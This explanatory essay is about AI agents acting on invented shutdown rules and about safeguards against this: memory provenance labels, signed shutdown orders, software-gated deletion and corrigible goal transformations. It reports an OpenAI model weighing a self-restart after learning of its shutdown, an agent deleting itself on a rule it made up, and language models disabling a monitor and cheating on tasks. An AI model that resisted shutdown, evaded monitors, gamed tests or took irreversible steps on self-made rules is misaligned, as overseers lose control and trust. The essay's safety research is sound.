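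In a test for unfounded stops, a model that suspects it is being tested could skew the results either way. It might ignore a planted rule because it looks like a trick, or obey it because that seems to be what the researchers want. The best protection is to make the job resemble real work, make the rule one line among hundreds of ordinary notes, and include no rule about stopping in most runs. Rodríguez and colleagues took a similar precaution by removing any vocabulary about fabrication from the prompts of the model that played the customer.

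A dull job also reduces role-play, which the prompts in Emergence World encouraged. But some companies give their agents names and personalities, which might make unfounded stops more common. To find out, the researchers could run the same combinations with and without a character and report the results separately.

Evidence from ordinary use avoids much of this problem because the model has no test to recognise. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. An internal model working as a research assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, then used the key to move itself to the new environment.

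OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams said that this wasn't yet misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. Although it is only one case, it is more informative than another scripted run because nobody designed the situation to elicit the behavior.

Operators could look for unfounded stops in the same way. Each time an agent ends itself with work left to do, they can search their records for a valid command or real rule that explains the stop. If they find none and have saved the agent's memory and context, they can try the four follow-ups on copies of an agent that stopped during real work.

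## Checks between a remembered rule and an irreversible act

Developers can intervene at each step between the audit agent's first guess and the end of its process, but most of the evidence for their methods comes from small tests or settings unrelated to shutdown.

### Labels on memories

A provenance label records who wrote a memory, when, and on what evidence. For the audit agent's rule, it might look like this:

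| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Agents must stop after a failed audit. |
| Written by | The agent, while tidying its notes on day 16 |
| Based on | The weekly summary from day 9 |
| Original source | The agent's own guess on day 2 |
| Order from a principal | None |

The last two lines show that the rule has no authority. The software has to fill in those lines, because a model that is wrong about where a rule came from would repeat the error in the label.

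The label also has to carry over when entries are rewritten. One cautious method is to give each new entry no more authority than the least authoritative entry it draws on, so that a summary of guesses still counts as a guess. But a real instruction summarized together with a guess would lose its authority, so the software would have to store real instructions separately.

Kwon found that models mostly ignore a source named in the text of a memory, while Zhan and colleagues had much better results with separate authority labels. So it is probably safer for the software to act on the label than to rely on the model to read it. For example, the software could keep anything the agent wrote out of the part of the prompt reserved for rules. Labels can't help when the error happens within a single conversation, as when Claude Code mistook its own words for the user's.

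### Rules that the agent cannot edit

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that runs one agent continuously for weeks. The operator writes the agent's lasting commitments in a file the agent can't change while running. The agent's other memories go into records that the software adds to but doesn't normally edit or delete, so the operator can trace any stored fact to the step that produced it. Under this system, the audit agent could still have recorded its false rule, but not among the operator's commitments. In Emergence World, by contrast, an agent could add a "soul" entry with one tool call.

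Springdrift uses the commitments to check what the agent is about to do. A language model first scores how far an action departs from what the operator wants. If the score is too high, a fixed set of rules compares the reasons for the action with the commitments. Each reason or commitment has one of 14 priority levels and one of three strengths (required, advisable or irrelevant), and is marked as either possible or impossible to carry out. That makes 84 combinations, so there are 84 × 84 = 7,056 possible pairings of a reason with a commitment.

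Brady ran all 7,056 pairs. Every pair got a result, that result never varied, and making one side stronger never hurt its position. Brady acknowledges that this tests the logic of the rules and not whether the agent is safe in use. A language model still has to assign the right priority to a real action before the rules can compare anything.

The test can also miss a rule that doesn't work as described. Anything marked impossible is supposed to drop out before the comparison. At least one side is impossible in 5,292 pairs, but the rule fired in only 3,528, exactly half of all pairs, as though the software had checked only one side. The test didn't reveal the problem because every pair still got a result.

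Springdrift's response to a false shutdown rule is also unclear. In one of Brady's worked examples, the software forbids sending a client an unreviewed report because the request conflicts with a high-priority commitment that outranks it. In another, the same commitment outranks a harmless request for research, but the software allows the research because nothing has overridden the commitment, which was also true in the first example. If the operator had written that only the operator may end a run, the first example suggests that the software would stop the audit agent from ending itself, but the second suggests that it might not.

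The evidence from actual use is limited to one operator running one agent for 23 days. The software rejected or called for changes to 37% of the 4,835 items it checked. Brady attributes the high rate to active development, when the thresholds were still changing. Few operators would put up with so many interruptions for long. They would also have to keep the file of commitments up to date, since an instruction given only in conversation wouldn't be in it.

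### Letting notes expire

Springdrift also lowers its confidence in stored facts as they age:

confidence after t days = original confidence × 2^(−t/30)

A fact that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. Brady checked that the formula behaves as intended, but not whether agents that use it make fewer mistakes.

It would have made little difference to the audit agent, which wrote its rule on day 16 and obeyed it on day 23. By then, a confidence of 0.8 would have fallen only to 0.68. The agent also recorded that it had stopped "as required", and that entry would have started at full confidence. Halving confidence every three days would have lowered the rule's confidence to 0.16, but most of the agent's useful notes would have lost confidence just as fast.

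A firmer policy for rules about stopping would never let an agent end a run on the basis of a note it wrote itself, however recent, until a principal has confirmed the note. This requires someone to answer the agent's questions. The operator's own rules shouldn't fade, because a three-hour limit is as binding on day 60 as on day 1, which is another reason to store them separately from the agent's notes.

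### Shutdown orders that carry proof

An operator can prove that an order is real by signing it cryptographically. The operator's computer uses a secret key to produce a code that is valid only for that message, and the agent's software checks the code with a matching public key. An agent that writes "the operator told me to stop" in its notes can't produce a valid signature for that order without the secret key. Signature tests by Biyani and colleagues suggest that checking needn't make agents less obedient.

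An agent with a memory can act on an old shutdown order even if it checks the signature. Suppose that on 3 March the operator signs an order to stop, then restarts the agent the next day. If the agent saved a copy of the order, it might find the copy in June, check the signature, and stop again. An order should therefore include the agent's name, the action and an expiry date, and the software should keep a list of orders it has already carried out. The check should also happen at the moment of shutdown, because an agent can wrongly remember having made it earlier.

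The operator must also be the only one who can use the operator's channel. One of Springdrift's tools let helper agents ask the operator a question, but their messages reached the main agent as if the operator had typed them. Springdrift applies fewer checks to messages typed by the operator, so a false order sent this way would probably have received less scrutiny. The main agent noticed odd patterns in its conversations and identified the flaw, and Brady then replaced the tool.

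### A last step that software controls

An agent that is sure of its rule may not look for proof of it. Akkil and colleagues therefore recommend that software check a condition before it carries out a dangerous tool call. An instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it, and they expect that models sometimes won't under long use or pressure. A software check blocks the call whenever the condition isn't met, whatever the agent believes or claims.

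Emergence World had simple checks of this kind. For example, agents could vote only at the town hall, and some social actions needed the other agent's consent. Akkil and colleagues call these a weak form of the idea and suggest stronger conditions, such as a signed authorisation. A deletion tool for the audit agent could work like this:

1. The agent asks to delete itself and gives its reason.
2. The software looks for a signed order that names this agent, calls for deletion, hasn't lapsed and hasn't been used before.
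3. If it finds one, it deletes the agent. Otherwise it pauses the agent and sends the operator the agent's reason, along with the label of any memory that the agent cited.

With this tool, the audit agent could be completely convinced of its rule and still not delete itself.

However, the software checks only the condition its designers chose. Emergence World's software counted votes without checking the reasons for them, so a vote Mira cast because of an invented law would have counted like any other.

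Designers also have to cover every route to the same result. An agent with command-line access might kill its own process or erase its own files without calling the deletion tool. Preventing this means restricting what the agent's account can do on the machine, which may interfere with its normal work. Akkil and colleagues consider such checks plausible, but say nobody has tested how they work together with other forms of oversight over long periods.

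### Different rules for pausing and deleting

An agent that demands proof may refuse a real order. The operator might have lost the key, or might be trying to stop the agent in an emergency from someone else's phone. An agent that wants to finish its task could also use the missing signature as an excuse. This is a serious objection if the agent needs proof before it will stop at all, but it loses most of its force if the agent needs proof only for something that nobody can undo:

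| | Pause | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for it | Anyone who plausibly speaks for the operator, or the agent itself | A principal with authority to delete the agent |
| Proof needed first | None | A current signed order |
| What happens if a real order lacks proof | The agent pauses anyway | The agent stays paused until the proof arrives |
| What a false order costs if the agent obeys it | Working time | The agent and its memory |

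Under these rules, a missing signature can delay deletion, but it isn't a reason for the agent to keep working. The operator should also be able to stop the agent from outside, for example by turning off its machine, without the agent's cooperation or the proof that the agent's own tools require.

The drawback is that strangers can interrupt the agent more easily. An intruder who can pause a security agent with an unsigned message can disable it without deleting it. Such an agent should hand over to a backup when it pauses, or its operator may require proof for pausing as well. If the audit agent had paused, it would have lost at most a night's work, and the operator would have found out about the false rule on day 23.

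### Goals that accept correction

Developers can also change what the agent is trying to achieve. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sets out a way to turn almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist correction. It treats shutdown as one kind of update to the agent's goal, which people send through a channel that the developers have designated. The method has four steps:

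1. Split every action into two versions, one in which the agent accepts any update that arrives and one in which it refuses. Refusing is free, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking updates in other ways.
2. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal in the long run if the agent refused updates.
3. Pay the agent that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether it accepts updates or refuses them. Nothing that happens later affects its reward, so it gains nothing by surviving.
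4. Add a small bonus for choosing the version that accepts updates.

In short:

reward = long-run value of the action if the agent refuses updates + bonus if it accepts them

Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, past a spot where it may receive a shutdown order, or first take a detour to disable such orders. With made-up values and a bonus of 1, its choices look like this:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
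|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Take the detour, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept updates | 9 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 4 | 11 |

The last choice now ranks best instead of worst. The robot gets the bonus whether or not an order arrives, so it also has no reason to provoke one. This avoids the problem Soares and colleagues found with rewarding an agent for shutting down.

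Hudson tested the method on simulated agents that had to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile sent a shutdown order 90% of the time, but only one was a designated channel, and the agent could disable either tile by pressing a button. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown from the designated tile in 89% of runs, about as often as it sent an order. In the remaining runs, they reached the target without shutting down on the other tile. Four other types of agent, including two that received a reward for shutting down, accepted the designated tile's orders in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse an order often disabled the designated tile instead.

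In another simulation, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit could trigger an update. Agents with a large reward for being updated accepted updates nearly as often as those with the transformed goal. But they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to go and get updated, which is a simple case of an agent seeking its own correction.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs, but in only 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. With that prompt, they still cheated in 92% of runs, so it made them easier to stop without making them more honest about the task.

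This experiment changed only the prompt and didn't include a version that told the models to leave the monitor alone. A plain instruction might have worked as well, as it did in Google DeepMind's shutdown test. Hudson expects that training models on the transformed goal would make the effect more robust, but hasn't tested this on language models.

### Whether such an agent would obey an imagined update

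An agent with a transformed goal might still act on an update it only imagined, depending on who carries out the shutdown. In the tile experiment, the simulation carried it out and the agent only decided whether to accept an order if one came, so imagining an order would have had no effect.

A language-model agent may have to end its own process when it reads an order to stop. Suppose it values continuing an audit at 10 and ending its process at 0, and gets a bonus of 1 for being willing to accept updates. Continuing while willing to accept updates is then worth 11, and ending its process is worth at most 1, so the agent would ignore both imagined and real orders to stop. If the developers instead made ending the process part of accepting an update, the agent would stop whenever it believed an order had arrived, even if it had imagined the order. The method therefore works best when outside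 software verifies the order and performs the shutdown.

The method also doesn't change the agent's beliefs. If the original goal includes following company rules, and the agent believes a rule forbids it to continue, it may value continuing at −5 instead of 10. Ending its process is then the better choice under both the original and the transformed goal. None of the three experiments tested this. The closest they came to a false order was the undesignated tile, which the agents could always tell apart from the real channel.

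Letting the agent refuse updates without penalty creates a further risk. If training fails to make it prefer accepting them, its developers will have built an agent that can refuse every correction.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published guidance on how their models should respond to shutdown. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version adds principles on cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown, and others on using memories of past conversations, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

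The guidance on memory is more relevant to invented rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A remembered rule is then evidence of someone's wishes, not an order, and the model can check it by asking. In *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that it wanted models to follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. That list doesn't include an agent's own notes, but an agent that mistakes its own guess for a developer's instruction will think the list covers it.

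Anthropic's constitution for Claude also asks the model not to undermine people's legitimate efforts to stop it. Claude can treat calls for caution with less suspicion, and a false shutdown order can easily look like one. Less suspicion makes sense for an order to pause, but it would be a poor reason for an agent to delete itself.

*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct bars its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The ban on hidden reasoning could help with invented rules, because an operator can correct a false rule more easily if the agent discloses that it is following it. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

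These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A ban on resisting shutdown also doesn't cover what a model should do about an order it only remembers.

Worked examples could fill that gap if they dealt with hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model anything about hard cases. In a harder example, an agent would find a note in its memory saying that it must delete itself after a failed audit, but no matching order in the operator's records. A good answer would have the agent pause, show the operator the note and ask whether anyone had made such a rule.
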